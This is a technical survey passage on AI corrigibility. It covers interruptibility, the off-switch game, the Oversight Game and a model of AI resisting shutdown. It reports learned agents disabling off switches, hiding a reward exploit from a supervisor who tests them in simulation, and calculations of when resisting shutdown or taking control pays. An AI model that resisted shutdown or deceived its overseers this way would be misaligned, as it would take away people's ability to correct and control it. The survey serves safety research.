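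Some of these methods make an agent act as if an event could never happen. Others let the reward depend on an event without giving the agent a reason to bring the event about. A third kind changes the agent's reward function partway through and adds a compensating reward. Suppose an agent expects a further return of 8 under its present reward function and 2 under the new one. A compensating reward of 6 at the moment of the change leaves it with nothing to gain by preventing or hastening the change. The paper notes a weakness in this method: the agent would neither gain nor lose expected reward by deleting the compensation scheme, so it has no reason to preserve it.

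The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) distinguishes the two main proposals by what the programmers change. Under "utility indifference", the agent doesn't mind changes to its goals, while a safely interruptible agent doesn't mind changes to its behaviour. MIRI treats each as one part of a stronger property, "corrigibility", which means that the agent recognises it may be flawed and helps its operators correct or replace it.

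### Supervisors that respond to the whole policy

In Orseau and Armstrong's model, interruptions in an MDP depend only on the agent's current state. A real supervisor might also test the agent somewhere else first and treat it according to the result. Langlois and Everitt (2021), in *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified*, extended the model to cover this. Their modified-action MDP adds one element to the standard model:

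P_A(a | π, s), the probability that action a is executed in state s when the agent's policy is π.

In an ordinary MDP, the probability that action a is carried out in state s is π(a | s), the probability that the agent chooses it. In the new model, it can depend on the whole policy π, including what the agent would do in other states. This covers a supervisor who runs the agent in a simulation or inspects its neural network before letting it proceed. It also covers accidents, such as a damaged motor that no longer carries out certain movements.

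Langlois and Everitt separate two ways in which a learning algorithm might get around such modifications.

- With an *adversarial state incentive*, the algorithm favours policies that lead to states with less interference. The agent might hide from the supervisor or disable an off switch in advance.
- With an *adversarial policy incentive*, the algorithm shapes the policy itself so that it doesn't trigger the interference. The agent might choose actions that the supervisor's rule doesn't catch, or its network might develop a structure that looks harmless on inspection.

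The objective that an algorithm satisfies once training has converged determines which of these incentives it has. The following four objectives all lead to an optimal policy in an ordinary MDP, but they can lead to different policies when the executed action can differ from the chosen one.

**Reward maximisation** selects the policy with the highest expected return, taking the supervisor's overrides into account. Evolution strategies do this by testing variants of a whole policy and moving towards those with higher total reward, without using information about individual steps. This objective creates both incentives.

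**Bellman optimality**, the objective behind Q-learning, requires that Q(s, a) = R(s, a) + γ E[max Q(s′, a′)], where E is the average over possible next states. The supervisor's rule P_A does not appear in this equation, so the solution is the same for every supervisor and the agent has neither incentive.

**Virtual policy value** replaces the maximum with the value of the action that the agent's own policy would choose in s′. P_A is again absent, and so are both incentives. The matching algorithm, which Langlois and Everitt call Virtual Sarsa, uses the same fix as Safe Sarsa.

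**Empirical policy value** uses the action that the agent executes in s′, as ordinary Sarsa does, so its estimates of future value include the effect of P_A. But the agent chooses its present action by comparing the actions in its table as though it could execute any of them. It therefore has the state incentive but not the policy incentive.

The last objective sometimes has no solution. Langlois and Everitt give an example in which one action is worth 2, a second −2, and a third more than 2 as long as the agent doesn't choose it with certainty. An agent that maximises value should then always choose the third action. But once it does, the supervisor replaces that action with the second, the value of the third drops to −0.8, and the agent should switch to the first. The third is then worth more than 2 again, so no policy is stable. They prove that when a solution exists, Sarsa converges to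 it, provided that the agent keeps trying every action in every state and gradually stops choosing at random.

### A supervisor that tests the agent in simulation

Langlois and Everitt built a small environment called Simulation-Oversight to show how far these objectives diverge. The agent first chooses whether to do a task in simulation or in reality, and 10 per cent of the time it gets the opposite of what it chose. It can then complete the task honestly or exploit a flaw in the reward. Honest completion earns 0 in simulation and 2 in reality, while exploiting the flaw earns 1 in simulation and 3 in reality. Whenever the agent enters reality, the supervisor runs the agent's policy in simulation. If the simulated agent exploits the flaw, the supervisor aborts the real task and the agent receives −3.

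| Policy | First choice | In simulation | In reality | Expected return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning and Virtual Sarsa | Reality | Exploit | Exploit | 0.9 × (−3) + 0.1 × 1 = −2.6 |
| Empirical Sarsa | Simulation | Exploit | Exploit | 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × (−3) = 0.6 |
| Honest completion | Reality | Complete | Complete | 0.9 × 2 + 0.1 × 0 = 1.8 |
| Evolution strategy | Reality | Complete | Exploit | 0.9 × 3 + 0.1 × 0 = 2.7 |

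Each algorithm reached the policy shown for it in all 100 training runs. None learned to complete the task honestly in both places. The algorithms that learn a table of values began with the honest policy because of the order in which the program broke ties, but training then led them to a policy with a lower return.

The Q-learning agent keeps trying to exploit because of how it records rewards. When the supervisor aborts the task, the executed action is "abort", so the −3 goes into the entry for aborting. The entry for exploiting in reality changes only when the agent actually exploits. During training, the agent picks an action at random 10 per cent of the time, so about one simulated run in 15 shows something other than exploitation. The supervisor then lets the real agent act, and exploiting earns it 3. The agent thus correctly learns that exploiting would be the best action if it could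 carry it out.

Empirical Sarsa learns that acting in reality leads to bad outcomes, so it goes back to the simulation, where nobody checks it. But it doesn't connect its behaviour in simulation with the aborts. When it compares the two actions there, exploiting gives a reward of 1 and completing gives 0.

The evolution strategy finds the policy that earns the most reward, which behaves well in the test and exploits the flaw when it matters. Langlois and Everitt call this a kind of "treacherous turn", Bostrom's term for when an agent cooperates until it can gain by stopping. Training found this workaround without planning, since the algorithm received only a total reward for each policy it tried and had no representation of a supervisor or a test. Finding it took orders of magnitude more data than the other algorithms needed to converge.

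Langlois and Everitt conclude that Q-learning and Virtual Sarsa are arguably the preferable agents here, although they earn the least reward. These agents attempt the exploit openly in both places, so the supervisor can see that the reward has a flaw, whereas the evolution strategy conceals the flaw.

### The off switch and the whisky

Earlier experiments had produced the same split between algorithms. In *AI Safety Gridworlds*, Leike, Martic and colleagues (2017) built a series of small grid environments, each posing one safety problem. The agent moves one cell at a time, loses 1 point per step and gains 50 for reaching the goal. An episode lasts at most 100 steps.

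In the off-switch task, the agent must go through a narrow corridor to reach the goal. At one cell in the corridor, it has a 50 per cent chance of being interrupted and held in place until the episode ends. It can prevent the interruption by first stepping on a button. *Discovering Agentic Safety Specifications from 1-Bit Danger Signals* (2026), which reuses the task, gives the direct route as 8 steps and the route via the button as 12. The agent earns 50 points for reaching the goal and loses one point per step, so the button route always returns 38. The direct route returns 42 half the time and −100 the other half, for an average of −29. The designers want the agent to leave the button alone, but an agent that maximises reward will press it.

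Leike and colleagues tested two algorithms that use neural networks. A2C, a policy-gradient method, directly adjusts the probabilities of actions according to the reward that follows them. It learned to press the button. Rainbow, a descendant of Q-learning, ignored the interruptions and took the direct route, as Orseau and Armstrong's theory predicts.

The whisky task reverses what the designers want. A bottle of whisky stands between the agent and a pot of gold worth 50 points. Drinking it earns 5 points, but afterwards the agent moves at random 90 per cent of the time. Drinking would be the best choice if the agent kept control of its movements, because the route through the whisky is also two steps shorter. *Discovering Agentic Safety Specifications from 1-Bit Danger Signals* gives a return of 44 for walking round the bottle and about 1 for going through it. Rainbow drank the whisky, but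 it learned to walk round the bottle when Leike and colleagues gave it a Sarsa update.

Langlois and Everitt ran their four algorithms on both the off-switch and whisky tasks, using a smaller grid for the whisky task. Q-learning and Virtual Sarsa left the off switch working and drank the whisky, while Empirical Sarsa and the evolution strategy disabled the off switch and avoided the whisky. Virtual Sarsa's off-switch result was less steady than the others, as individual runs moved back and forth between leaving the switch working and disabling it. Langlois and Everitt attribute this to the fixed learning rate they used in that task.

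No algorithm passed both tests, because in the model a supervisor's interruption and the effect of drinking whisky both replace the action the agent chose. An algorithm that ignores such replacements will tolerate the off switch but will also fail to learn that whisky is harmful. One that takes them into account will learn to avoid both the whisky and the interruption.

Designers can get the right result in both tasks by choosing which action the agent records for each kind of interference. A Q-learning agent that records the executed action ignores the interference. If it records its proposed action, it treats the interference as part of the environment and learns to avoid the whisky. This approach works only when the interference depends on the agent's choice in the current state, so it wouldn't help with a supervisor who tests the agent in simulation.

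How an agent responds to being overridden depends on whether its estimate of the next state uses the executed action. Leike and colleagues had suggested that the response depends on whether the algorithm is on-policy, meaning it learns the value of the policy it is following, or off-policy, meaning it can learn about a different policy. Virtual Sarsa is a counterexample because it is on-policy but ends up with the same policy as Q-learning, which is off-policy.

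### Where the indifference ends

These results refute the claim that reinforcement learning by itself makes an agent resist interference. Q-learning, a form of reinforcement learning, converges under the right conditions to a policy that leaves the off switch alone, even though pressing the button would earn more. When overridden, Q-learning keeps choosing the banned action and failing to carry it out, rather than moving to the nearest unblocked strategy.

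This indifference covers only the replacement of actions, though. *AI Safety Gridworlds* includes a task in which the agent can take a shortcut to the goal. A supervisor is visibly present half the time, and the agent loses 30 points for taking the shortcut only when the supervisor is there. Both A2C and Rainbow learned to take the shortcut whenever the supervisor was absent. A penalty is part of the reward, so Q-learning adapts to it as readily as any other algorithm.

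Switching the agent off so that it receives no further reward isn't covered either, because the interruption then changes which state comes next, and Q-learning learns about states. The off-switch task avoids this problem because the supervisor holds the agent in place by overriding its moves. Rainbow's good result also depended on Leike and colleagues altering their code so that the agent learned from the action it was forced to take ("up", for example) and not from the one it had proposed ("left").

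Multi-step returns, a common way of speeding up learning, can also weaken the agent's indifference to overrides. Q-learning adds the reward from one real step to its stored estimate of the rewards that follow. Many later versions, including the standard Rainbow, first add up the rewards from several real steps, which include the effects of any override. Leike and colleagues turned this feature off for their tests. They report that with three-step returns, the agent quickly learns to avoid the whisky. The same mechanism would let it learn about an off switch.

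The guarantees also apply only in the limit of infinite training, and only to agents that store a separate value for each state and action in a table. An agent that uses a neural network shares parameters among states and never visits all of them, so the proofs don't cover it. The Rainbow experiment suggests that the behaviour can carry over to such agents, but it tested only one small grid.

Another way to get an agent to leave the button alone is to teach it what people want. Unlike indifference, this approach relies on human approval. *Parenting* (2019) trained an agent on human input in the off-switch task, with 50 queries per run. The trained agent never pressed the button in 100 trials.

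### Policy gradients and language models

Developers usually train language models with policy-gradient methods, which are not among the four objectives. The oldest of these methods, REINFORCE, changes the policy's parameters in proportion to

G × ∇ log π(a | s),

where G is the return that followed the action. In words, it makes an action more likely if a high return came after it and less likely if a low one did. The formula has no maximum over actions that the agent might have taken. G is the return that really occurred, with all the supervisor's interventions included, so the method penalises early actions that lead to costly interference later. It therefore has the state incentive, which fits with A2C's pressing the button.

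Leike and colleagues wrote that policy-gradient methods are not safely interruptible, but that a simple modification sometimes makes them so. Orseau and Armstrong had earlier written that it was unclear whether policy-search methods could easily be made safely interruptible.

The policy incentive is harder to settle. Suppose a policy-gradient agent faces the Simulation-Oversight task, learns from the actions it proposes, and keeps separate probabilities for each state. In simulation, exploiting earns a reward of 1 and completing earns 0, so exploiting becomes more likely. The resulting loss of reward occurs in other episodes, those in reality, and the update attributes it to the actions proposed there. The agent should therefore learn to choose the simulation and exploit it, for a return of 0.6, as Empirical Sarsa does. It wouldn't discover the treacherous turn this way. The result might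 differ if the agent used a neural network that shared parameters between the two settings. It might also differ if a developer trained many versions and kept the one with the best results in real use, because this selects among whole policies, as an evolution strategy does.

Langlois and Everitt tested REINFORCE when it learns from the executed actions instead, in an environment with three actions worth 1, 0 and −1. The more probability the policy gives an action, the less often the environment executes it. Q-learning put all its probability on the best action and averaged −0.46. The evolution strategy learned to favour the worst action, which made the environment mostly execute the best one, and averaged 0.55. On average, REINFORCE's final policies split their probability almost evenly between the best and the middle action, which gives −0.54, the lowest return of all. Langlois and Everitt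 left a precise account of this behaviour to future work. Part of the reason must be that REINFORCE's update formula assumes the agent's own policy generated the actions. When a supervisor generates some of them, the update no longer points towards higher reward.

Conrad, Panda and colleagues (2026) address this problem in PPO, a policy-gradient method widely used to train language models. In *Interruption-Aware Recurrent Reinforcement Learning for UAS Navigation Under Temporary Overrides*, they trained simulated drones that a pilot or a safety system could temporarily take over, using a version of the modified-action MDP in which the agent sees only part of its surroundings. PPO trains an actor, which chooses actions, and a critic, which estimates the return. During an override, they removed the actor's usual learning signal, so that it received no credit or blame for proposed actions that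 were not carried out. The critic kept learning from what actually happened.

This change resembles the one that produced Safe Sarsa, but it doesn't guarantee the same property. The critic's estimates include the effects of overrides, and the actor uses those estimates to judge the steps before and after an override. The actor could therefore still learn to avoid situations where overrides tend to reduce its reward. The experiment doesn't show whether it would, because the researchers scheduled the training overrides at random times and the drone couldn't prevent them.

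An agent with no tendency to resist an override may still behave worse after one. The drones carry a memory of what they have recently observed, and during an override that memory fills up with the results of another pilot's decisions. After they regained control, they were more likely to collide with other aircraft. The best of three redesigned networks, which received a signal that an override was in progress, reduced these collisions by 74 per cent compared with an ordinary network trained under the same interruptions.

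How a language model learns to respond to interference depends largely on where the interference takes place. When software blocks a command from a model working as an agent, the training data normally contain the original command followed by an error message. The block is then part of the environment, and training favours whatever gets past it. This resembles Q-learning with proposed actions, where the indifference disappears. If a monitor reads the transcript and lowers the reward, training likewise favours transcripts that the monitor passes. The blind spot in the Simulation-Oversight example remains only for checks whose consequences fall in another episode.

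*ShutdownMod* (2026) tests how models respond to shutdown requests partway through a task, and its related work includes both proposals for removing the incentive to resist and tests of frontier models. A test on a finished model can show whether it resists, but the result alone can't show whether the cause was the learning rule, the reward or the text the model was first trained on. To isolate the effect of the learning rule, researchers would have to train copies of one model in the same interrupted environment, with the same reward, and change only how the update treats overridden actions.

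## The off-switch game

A Q-learning agent can leave an off switch alone because its updates ignore what the switch does. In *The Off-Switch Game*, Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) proved that an agent that takes full account of the switch would still prefer to keep it working if the agent is trying to serve the human, is unsure what the human wants, and expects the human to press the switch for good reasons.

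### The rules and the basic result

A robot and a human play the game, which concerns one action the robot could take. The action is worth U to the human, and U may be negative. The human knows U, but the robot has only a probability distribution over it. The robot moves first and has three options.

- It can act at once and bypass the human, for instance by disabling the off switch. The result is worth U.
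- It can switch itself off, which is worth 0.
- It can announce the action and wait. The human then either allows it, for a value of U, or switches the robot off, for 0.

All of these are values to the human, and the robot tries to make them as high as possible.

A rational human allows the action when U is zero or more and otherwise switches the robot off. Waiting therefore yields whichever is larger, U or 0, so it never does worse than acting or switching off. The average gain from waiting is

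Δ = E[max(U, 0)] − max(E[U], 0),

where E is the average over the robot's beliefs. The gain is positive whenever the robot thinks that U might be positive and might be negative.

Suppose the robot believes the action is worth +10 with probability 0.6 and −10 with probability 0.4. Acting without waiting is worth 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2 on average. A faultless human allows the good action and stops the bad one, so waiting for the human's decision is worth 0.6 × 10 = 6 on average. The gain of 4 is the average loss the human prevents.

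If the robot were certain that the action was worth 10, acting and waiting would both yield 10, so it would gain nothing by keeping the switch. The robot gains from waiting only because the human's decision reveals information about U. In an ordinary MDP, an agent unsure of its reward function can replace the possible rewards with their average and behave exactly as before, because it cannot learn more about them. The off switch lets the robot learn more, but only if the human's decision depends on U. If the human pressed the switch at random half the time, waiting would be worth 1, and the robot would do better to disable the switch. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compare such a random shutdown to a lightning strike.

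### A human who makes mistakes

Now suppose the human makes the wrong decision with probability ε, whether the action is good or bad. Waiting is worth

0.6 × (1 − ε) × 10 − 0.4 × ε × 10 = 6 − 10ε,

which beats acting only while ε is below 0.4. This threshold is the same as the probability that the action is harmful. If the robot thinks the action is good with some probability p above one half, acting is worth 20p − 10 and waiting is worth 10p − 10ε, so waiting is better only when ε is less than 1 − p. In other words, when a good action gains as much as a bad one loses, the robot waits only if the human is less likely to be wrong than the robot is. A robot that is 99 per cent sure will bypass any human who errs more than one time in a hundred.

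Hadfield-Menell and colleagues accept this consequence. A self-driving car that takes a toddler to preschool, they point out, should not offer the toddler an off switch. They also analysed a human who errs mostly when little is at stake, facing a robot whose belief about U is a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ². The gain from waiting is then

Δ = σ² E[π′] − |μ| Pr(C).

Here π is the probability that the human allows an action worth U, π′ is how steeply that probability rises with U, and C is the event that the human overrules the robot's best guess. The term |μ| Pr(C) is the expected loss from the human's corrections if they were random. The other term is the value of the information in those corrections, and it grows with the robot's uncertainty.

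In simulations, the robot produced the most value when its uncertainty matched the evidence it had. Extra uncertainty made it more willing to wait but less useful, and the loss in usefulness was larger when it had more actions to choose from.

*A Game-Theoretic Analysis of The Off-Switch Game* (Wängberg, Böörs and colleagues, 2017) dropped the assumptions about the shape of the robot's beliefs and the human's errors. It modelled an irrational human as a rational player who sometimes has the opposite preferences. The robot's choice then depends on five numbers: the probability that the action is good, its average value if good, its average value if bad, and how reliable the human is in each case.

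Separating the two kinds of error changes the result in the example. If the human wrongly blocks good actions with probability b and wrongly allows bad ones with probability w, waiting is worth 6 − 6b − 4w. If she never blocks a good action, waiting is better than acting at once even when she stops only a few bad ones, because acting at once would let all of them through. But if she blocks more than two thirds of good actions, waiting is worse even when she stops every bad one. The robot therefore has a reason to bypass a human who is too cautious. Wängberg and colleagues treat the game as non-cooperative because a robot whose whole purpose is to benefit the human can still come into conflict with a human it considers irrational.

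### Whose interests the robot serves

Uncertainty about what the human wants is not enough to make a robot defer. Suppose the human is faultless and the robot has the same beliefs as before, but it receives a reward of its own, worth 10, whenever it carries out the action. Acting without waiting yields 10. Waiting yields 10 only if the human allows the action, for an average of 6, so the robot should disable the switch.

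The off-switch game excludes this case. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues assume that the robot's goal "by design" is to optimise utility for the human. In models of conflict, the agent has a goal of its own that the human opposes. The post robot belongs with the conflict models because its reward for a delivery is the same whether or not it breaks glassware. The theorem covers only agents with the goal that Hadfield-Menell and colleagues assume, and developers would first have to build one. It therefore doesn't refute the prediction that agents trained on rewards like the post robot's will work around a block.

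### Whether the robot would choose to learn

Neth (2025) argues in *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed* that even a robot with the right aim might not defer. The paper starts from an example by Stuart Russell, one of the game's inventors, in which an assistant called Rob considers booking an expensive hotel for Alice. Rob thinks the booking's value to her could be anything from −40 to 60, with every value equally likely. Booking outright is worth 10 on average. Asking first is worth 18, because Alice approves 60 per cent of the time and the bookings she approves are worth 30 on average. If Rob instead thinks the value lies between −10 and 90, booking is worth 40 and asking is worth 40.5.

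A small rate of misunderstanding can erase a gain of 0.5. Neth considers a noisy channel over which Rob sometimes mistakes Alice's yes for a no, or the reverse. With the second set of numbers, Rob does better to book outright if he would mishear more than about 1.2 per cent of her answers.

Neth's other objection is that the robot might not value information. The off-switch theorem resembles Good's 1967 theorem that free information never lowers the expected value of a decision. Good's proof requires an agent that maximises expected utility and is certain that it will update its beliefs by the rules of probability. An agent that gives extra weight to the worst case can rationally refuse evidence because the evidence might mislead it. Exact updating is also too hard to compute in general, so a realistic robot can't be certain that it will update correctly, and any doubt about this makes refusing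 information rational in some situations. These points remove the guarantee that a robot will defer, but they don't show that refusals would be common.

### A sign error in the reward

In cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL), the general framework behind the off-switch game, a robot learns a person's goals from their behaviour. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) examines what happens when programmers make a mistake. In Carey's example, a robot chooses between a safe action worth 1 and a risky one that is equally likely to be worth 2 or −50, depending on a fact about the human's preferences that only the human knows. In 10 per cent of cases, the robot's reward function contains a sign error that turns the −50 into +54.

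The faulty robot therefore believes that the risky action is worth either 2 or 54. Both are more than 1, so it takes the risky action whatever the human tells it, even if the human orders it to shut down. It is still uncertain about the human's preferences, but stopping is not worthwhile under any possibility it considers. The fault coincides with the −50 outcome 5 per cent of the time, for an average loss of 2.5. Since no outcome is worth more than 2, the human can expect to lose by using this robot.

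Carey then hard-coded the robot to obey shutdown orders. The human can now order the safe action and shut down any robot that disobeys, which yields 1 in 90 per cent of cases and 0 in the rest, for an average of 0.9. But if a route avoids the place where the button works, the faulty robot takes it. Giving the robot a large reward for shutting down makes the sound robots shut down too, so the game yields nothing. Compensating the robot for the reward it loses, as some indifference methods do, works if the detour slightly reduces the robot's reward but fails if the detour slightly increases it.

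The faulty robot plans a workaround, although its designers meant it to serve the human. This doesn't contradict the theorem by Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, which assumes that the robot's beliefs about the human's preferences are correct. But as Carey points out, people need an off switch most when such an assumption has failed. Carey recommends a small shutdown module, simple enough for engineers to verify, that works even if the rest of the system contains large errors. The robot must also have no incentive to remove it. Carey thinks such a design is feasible but doesn't provide one.

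### Fully updated deference

The off-switch game ends after one decision, and the human's response is the robot's only evidence about U. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues noted that if there were other evidence, the robot might disable its switch, learn from that evidence and then decide. Arbital's *Problem of fully updated deference* makes this possibility a general objection.

In its example, an AI considers three utility functions equally likely to be right. It starts to pursue one, sees its programmers approach the off switch, and concludes that it chose the wrong one, which leaves the other two equally likely. Suppose, for illustration, that the AI could achieve a value of 100 if it knew which of the two was right. Without knowing, it can achieve 50 by compromising between them, while the humans, who do know, would achieve 70 after shutting it down. If those are the only options, the AI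 prefers to be shut down. But it could also avoid shutdown, observe people until it knows which function is right, and then pursue that one for a value close to 100.

An AI that foresees this has reason to resist from the start, while it is still uncertain. Making the AI believe it can't learn from people doesn't help, because it defers to them only if it believes their behaviour reflects the right utility function, and in that case it can learn by watching them. If some uncertainty can never be resolved, the AI averages over the remaining possibilities and acts as though it had a fixed goal.

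The argument assumes that the AI can resist shutdown without losing much and can learn what it needs without people's cooperation. If it depends on their answers, waiting may still be its best option. The harm from resistance depends on what the AI eventually learns. If it learns what people really want, they get 100 instead of 70 despite failing to stop it. If its learning method has a flaw like Carey's sign error, the AI can gather all the available evidence and still pursue the wrong goal, with no remaining reason to defer.

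The blog post *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (Astral Codex Ten, 2022) illustrates this with an AI that wants to fill the universe with paperclips in humanity's favourite colour. Once it has asked what the colour is, it has no further use for people. The post also reports an exchange between Russell and Eliezer Yudkowsky of MIRI. Russell argued that it is much easier to find a procedure for learning human preferences than to find the preferences directly, just as it is easier to write an algorithm for square roots than to guess the square root of a trillion-digit number. Yudkowsky agreed that the procedure would almost certainly be simpler than the preferences, but replied that nobody has a correct one, and that an AI with an incorrect one would still do best by extracting the information it needs and avoiding shutdown. Russell maintained that the AI would let itself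 be switched off, for the reasons given in the original paper.

They also disagreed about how to build such an agent. Astral Codex Ten argued that nobody knows how to give this kind of uncertainty to an AI trained by the usual methods. Russell answered that this is true only of systems based on deep learning, and that future systems might combine deep learning with parts that people can program directly.

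### When the robot and the human see different things

In the original game, the human knows everything relevant that the robot knows. In *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024) removed this assumption but kept the rational human and the shared payoff. In their main example, an AI assistant has some code that would delete files for the human. The human knows whether her computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of its operating system, and the assistant knows whether the code is legacy or modern. All four combinations are equally likely.

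| Computer | Legacy code | Modern code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

If the assistant always waits, the human learns nothing about the code. She should refuse on version 1.0, where running it would lose 1 on average, and allow it on version 2.0, where it would gain 2, so the average payoff is 1. The players do better if the assistant runs legacy code without asking and waits only when the code is modern. The human can then infer from a request for permission that the code is modern, refuse on version 1.0 and allow it on version 2.0, which raises the average payoff to 1.75. The human benefits on average even though the assistant bypasses the off switch half the time.

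Garber and colleagues proved that if one player knows everything the other knows, that player can make all the decisions without lowering the average payoff. When each player knows something the other doesn't, giving the human more information can make the assistant defer less. In a variant with three versions of the operating system, the assistant always waits if the human sees only the first digit of the version number. If she sees the whole number, the assistant runs one kind of code without asking, and the average payoff rises from 1 to 1.33. Letting the assistant send one more message can also make it go from always waiting to hardly ever waiting.

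These results make deference a poor test of whether an AI shares people's aims, since an assistant that shares them completely may still bypass the switch. The results also assume that asking for human feedback doesn't reduce the payoff. As Garber and colleagues note, Freedman and Gleave showed that the main results of the original game need this assumption too. In the hotel example with a gain of 0.5, Rob would not consult Alice if asking her reduced the payoff by more than 0.5.

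### The Oversight Game

*The Oversight Game* (Overman and Bayati, 2025) extends the off-switch game to many steps and replaces the robot's uncertainty about human preferences with learning from experience. It leaves an existing agent unchanged and adds a layer on top. At each step, the agent proposes an action, and the layer chooses to "play" (carry it out) or "ask" (ask for help). At the same time, the human chooses to "trust" or "oversee". The human can replace the action or shut the system down only if the layer asks and the human oversees.

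In the main version, both players receive the same reward. They lose a large amount for an unsafe action and a small amount each time the AI asks or the human oversees. One of the experiments sets these losses at 50 for an unsafe action and 0.1 each for asking and overseeing. With those values, a single step has these payoffs if oversight always substitutes a safe action.

| AI | Human | Proposed action is unsafe | Proposed action is safe |
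|---|---|---|---|
| Play | Trust | −50 | 0 |
| Play | Oversee | −50.1 | −0.1 |
| Ask | Trust | −50.1 | −0.1 |
| Ask | Oversee | −0.2 | −0.2 |

Both players do best if the AI asks and the human oversees when the action is unsafe, and if the AI plays and the human trusts when it is safe. But playing and trusting is also an equilibrium when the action is unsafe, meaning that neither player can gain by changing policy alone. If the human never oversees, the AI only loses by asking, and if the AI never asks, the human only loses by overseeing. This equilibrium can be disastrous, but it is easy to leave, because asking becomes worthwhile for the AI once the human oversees more than about one time in 500.

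Under the main theorem's two conditions, if an AI switches from asking to playing in one state without lowering its own expected return, the switch doesn't lower the human's expected return either.

The game must be a Markov potential game. This means that there is a single function Φ of both players' policies, and that whenever one player changes policy, that player's return changes by exactly as much as Φ does. The returns can then be written as

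V(AI) = Φ + a term that depends only on the human's policy

V(human) = Φ + a term that depends only on the AI's policy.

The other condition, the "ask-burden" assumption, is that the human's extra term doesn't fall when the AI switches from asking to playing. This rules out cases where the human benefits from being asked in some way that Φ leaves out. The proof uses the fact that the AI's extra term stays the same when only the AI changes policy, so if the AI's return doesn't fall, neither does Φ. The change in the human's return is the change in Φ plus the change in the human's extra term. Neither is negative, so the human's return doesn't fall.

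When both players have the same reward, their returns are identical, so both conditions hold automatically and the theorem is trivial. Overman and Bayati also give a version with separate rewards, in which the human can correct the system only by shutting it down. That version assumes the proposed action is worth at least as much to the human as to the AI, which excludes cases where the AI gains from an action the human would want to stop.

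They also prove a weaker guarantee for players whose rewards differ slightly. If each player's reward differs from a common one by at most κ per step, the human loses no more than 4κ/(1 − γ) when the AI switches to playing for its own benefit. With κ = 0.1 and γ = 0.99, this limit is 40, which is nearly as large as the penalty for an unsafe action. The guarantee is therefore weak when the agent is far-sighted (γ close to 1), even if the rewards differ only slightly.

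Overman and Bayati tested the shared-reward version on a small grid. They trained an agent to reach a goal, then put lava in three places along its route. When the AI asked and the human oversaw, the system took a random action that avoided the lava. Both players learned by trial and error, adapting to each other. The rate of unsafe actions fell from about 15 per cent to zero within 2,500 rounds of training, and the rate at which the players intervened fell from about 50 per cent to 28 per cent.

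In a second experiment, two copies of a 30-billion-parameter language model played the AI and the human in 144 scenarios involving tools such as email and smart locks. On 30 scenarios held out from training, the average reward rose from about −20 to 8.4. At risky steps, the AI asked 99.4 per cent of the time and the "human" oversaw 99.8 per cent of the time. At safe steps, these rates were 3.9 and 2.7 per cent. The experiment shows that two models that receive the same reward can learn when to involve each other. It doesn't test how real people would oversee an AI, or whether the AI would still ask if it could gain by not asking.

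Like the Oversight Game, *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) doesn't rely on the agent being unsure of human preferences. It replaces the usual single utility function with a strict ranking of values, so that no amount of a lower-ranked value can outweigh a higher-ranked one. It starts from an impossibility result for agents that only maximise expected reward, in a setting where an agent gets zero reward for ever once switched off, but positive reward while running, even in states that people consider catastrophic.

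## Shutdown as a conflict between two strategic parties

Unlike the robot in the off-switch game, an agent with a reward of its own may gain by stopping people from switching it off. The gain depends on how likely shutdown is, how far ahead the agent looks and how much it loses by resisting. *Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question* (Saklakov, 2026) combines these factors in a small model that can be used to calculate the largest loss an agent would accept to end human control.

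### The price of staying on

In the model, the agent earns a reward r at every step while it runs. At each step, the humans switch it off permanently with probability p. The agent can permanently end human control, but incurs a one-time penalty C. It earns no reward in the step when it does this, then earns r at every step forever.

An agent that complies is still running after t steps with probability (1 − p)^t, so its expected return is

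r + γ(1 − p)r + γ²(1 − p)²r + … = r/(1 − γ(1 − p)).

An agent that resists at once pays C and then receives γr + γ²r + …, which comes to

γr/(1 − γ) − C.

With r = 1 and a 1 per cent risk of shutdown per step, the returns are as follows.

| Discount factor | Complying | Resisting | Resisting pays if |
|---|---|---|---|
| γ = 0.99 | 50.25 | 99 − C | C is below 48.75 |
| γ = 0.9 | 9.17 | 9 − C | never |

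The far-sighted agent would give up almost 49 steps' worth of reward to escape the risk of shutdown, while the other agent wouldn't resist even if there were no penalty for doing so. Without a penalty, resisting increases an agent's expected discounted reward only when γ exceeds 1/(1 + √p), which is about 0.91 here.

That limit exists only because the agent loses one step's reward while taking control. If it kept that reward, resisting would be worth 10 to the agent with γ = 0.9, compared with 9.17 for complying.

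Saklakov also cites theorems that most goals favour staying on, and concludes that a misaligned agent (one whose reward includes no penalty for overpowering people) will almost always take over. The formulas support a narrower claim, since whether such an agent takes over depends on γ, p and C.

### Failed attempts and changing risks

In the model, resistance always succeeds. If it instead succeeds with probability s, and a failed attempt returns nothing, an agent that people can easily defeat has no reason to resist. With γ = 0.99 and C = 0, the expected return from resisting is 99s, which exceeds the 50.25 from not resisting only if s is above about 0.51. If 20 is subtracted for the attempt whether or not it succeeds, s must be above about 0.71.

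Saklakov also holds p fixed, although humans can change how often they use the switch. If they raise p to 0.1, complying is worth 9.17 to the far-sighted agent, and it would give up as much as 89.8 to escape. If they lower p to 0.001, complying is worth 91, and the agent would give up at most 8. Using the switch more often makes resistance more attractive, as long as shutdowns come at random.

Real operators are more likely to switch off an agent that misbehaves. If good behaviour reduced the risk of shutdown to one in 10,000 per step, complying would be worth 99.02, and the agent would not do better by resisting, even if resistance carried no penalty.

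### Pre-emptive shutdown

Saklakov next lets the humans choose between trusting the AI and shutting it down first. The table gives the humans' payoff, then the AI's.

| | AI cooperates | AI fights |
|---|---|---|
| Humans trust | High; high | Very low; the value of resisting |
| Humans strike first | Moderate; 0 | Low; low |

The paper's theorem states that no peaceful equilibrium exists if the AI loses nothing by resisting. The humans expect the AI to betray them, so they strike first, and the AI fights because it expects the strike. If the AI would lose something by resisting, peace can be an equilibrium.

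The theorem is right about the case where resisting is strictly better for the AI than complying. The AI would then fight humans who trusted it, so trust and cooperation can't be stable. But if resisting and complying are worth exactly the same to the AI, it gains nothing by switching to a fight, and humans do best to trust an AI that cooperates. Trust and cooperation are then still an equilibrium, contrary to the theorem.

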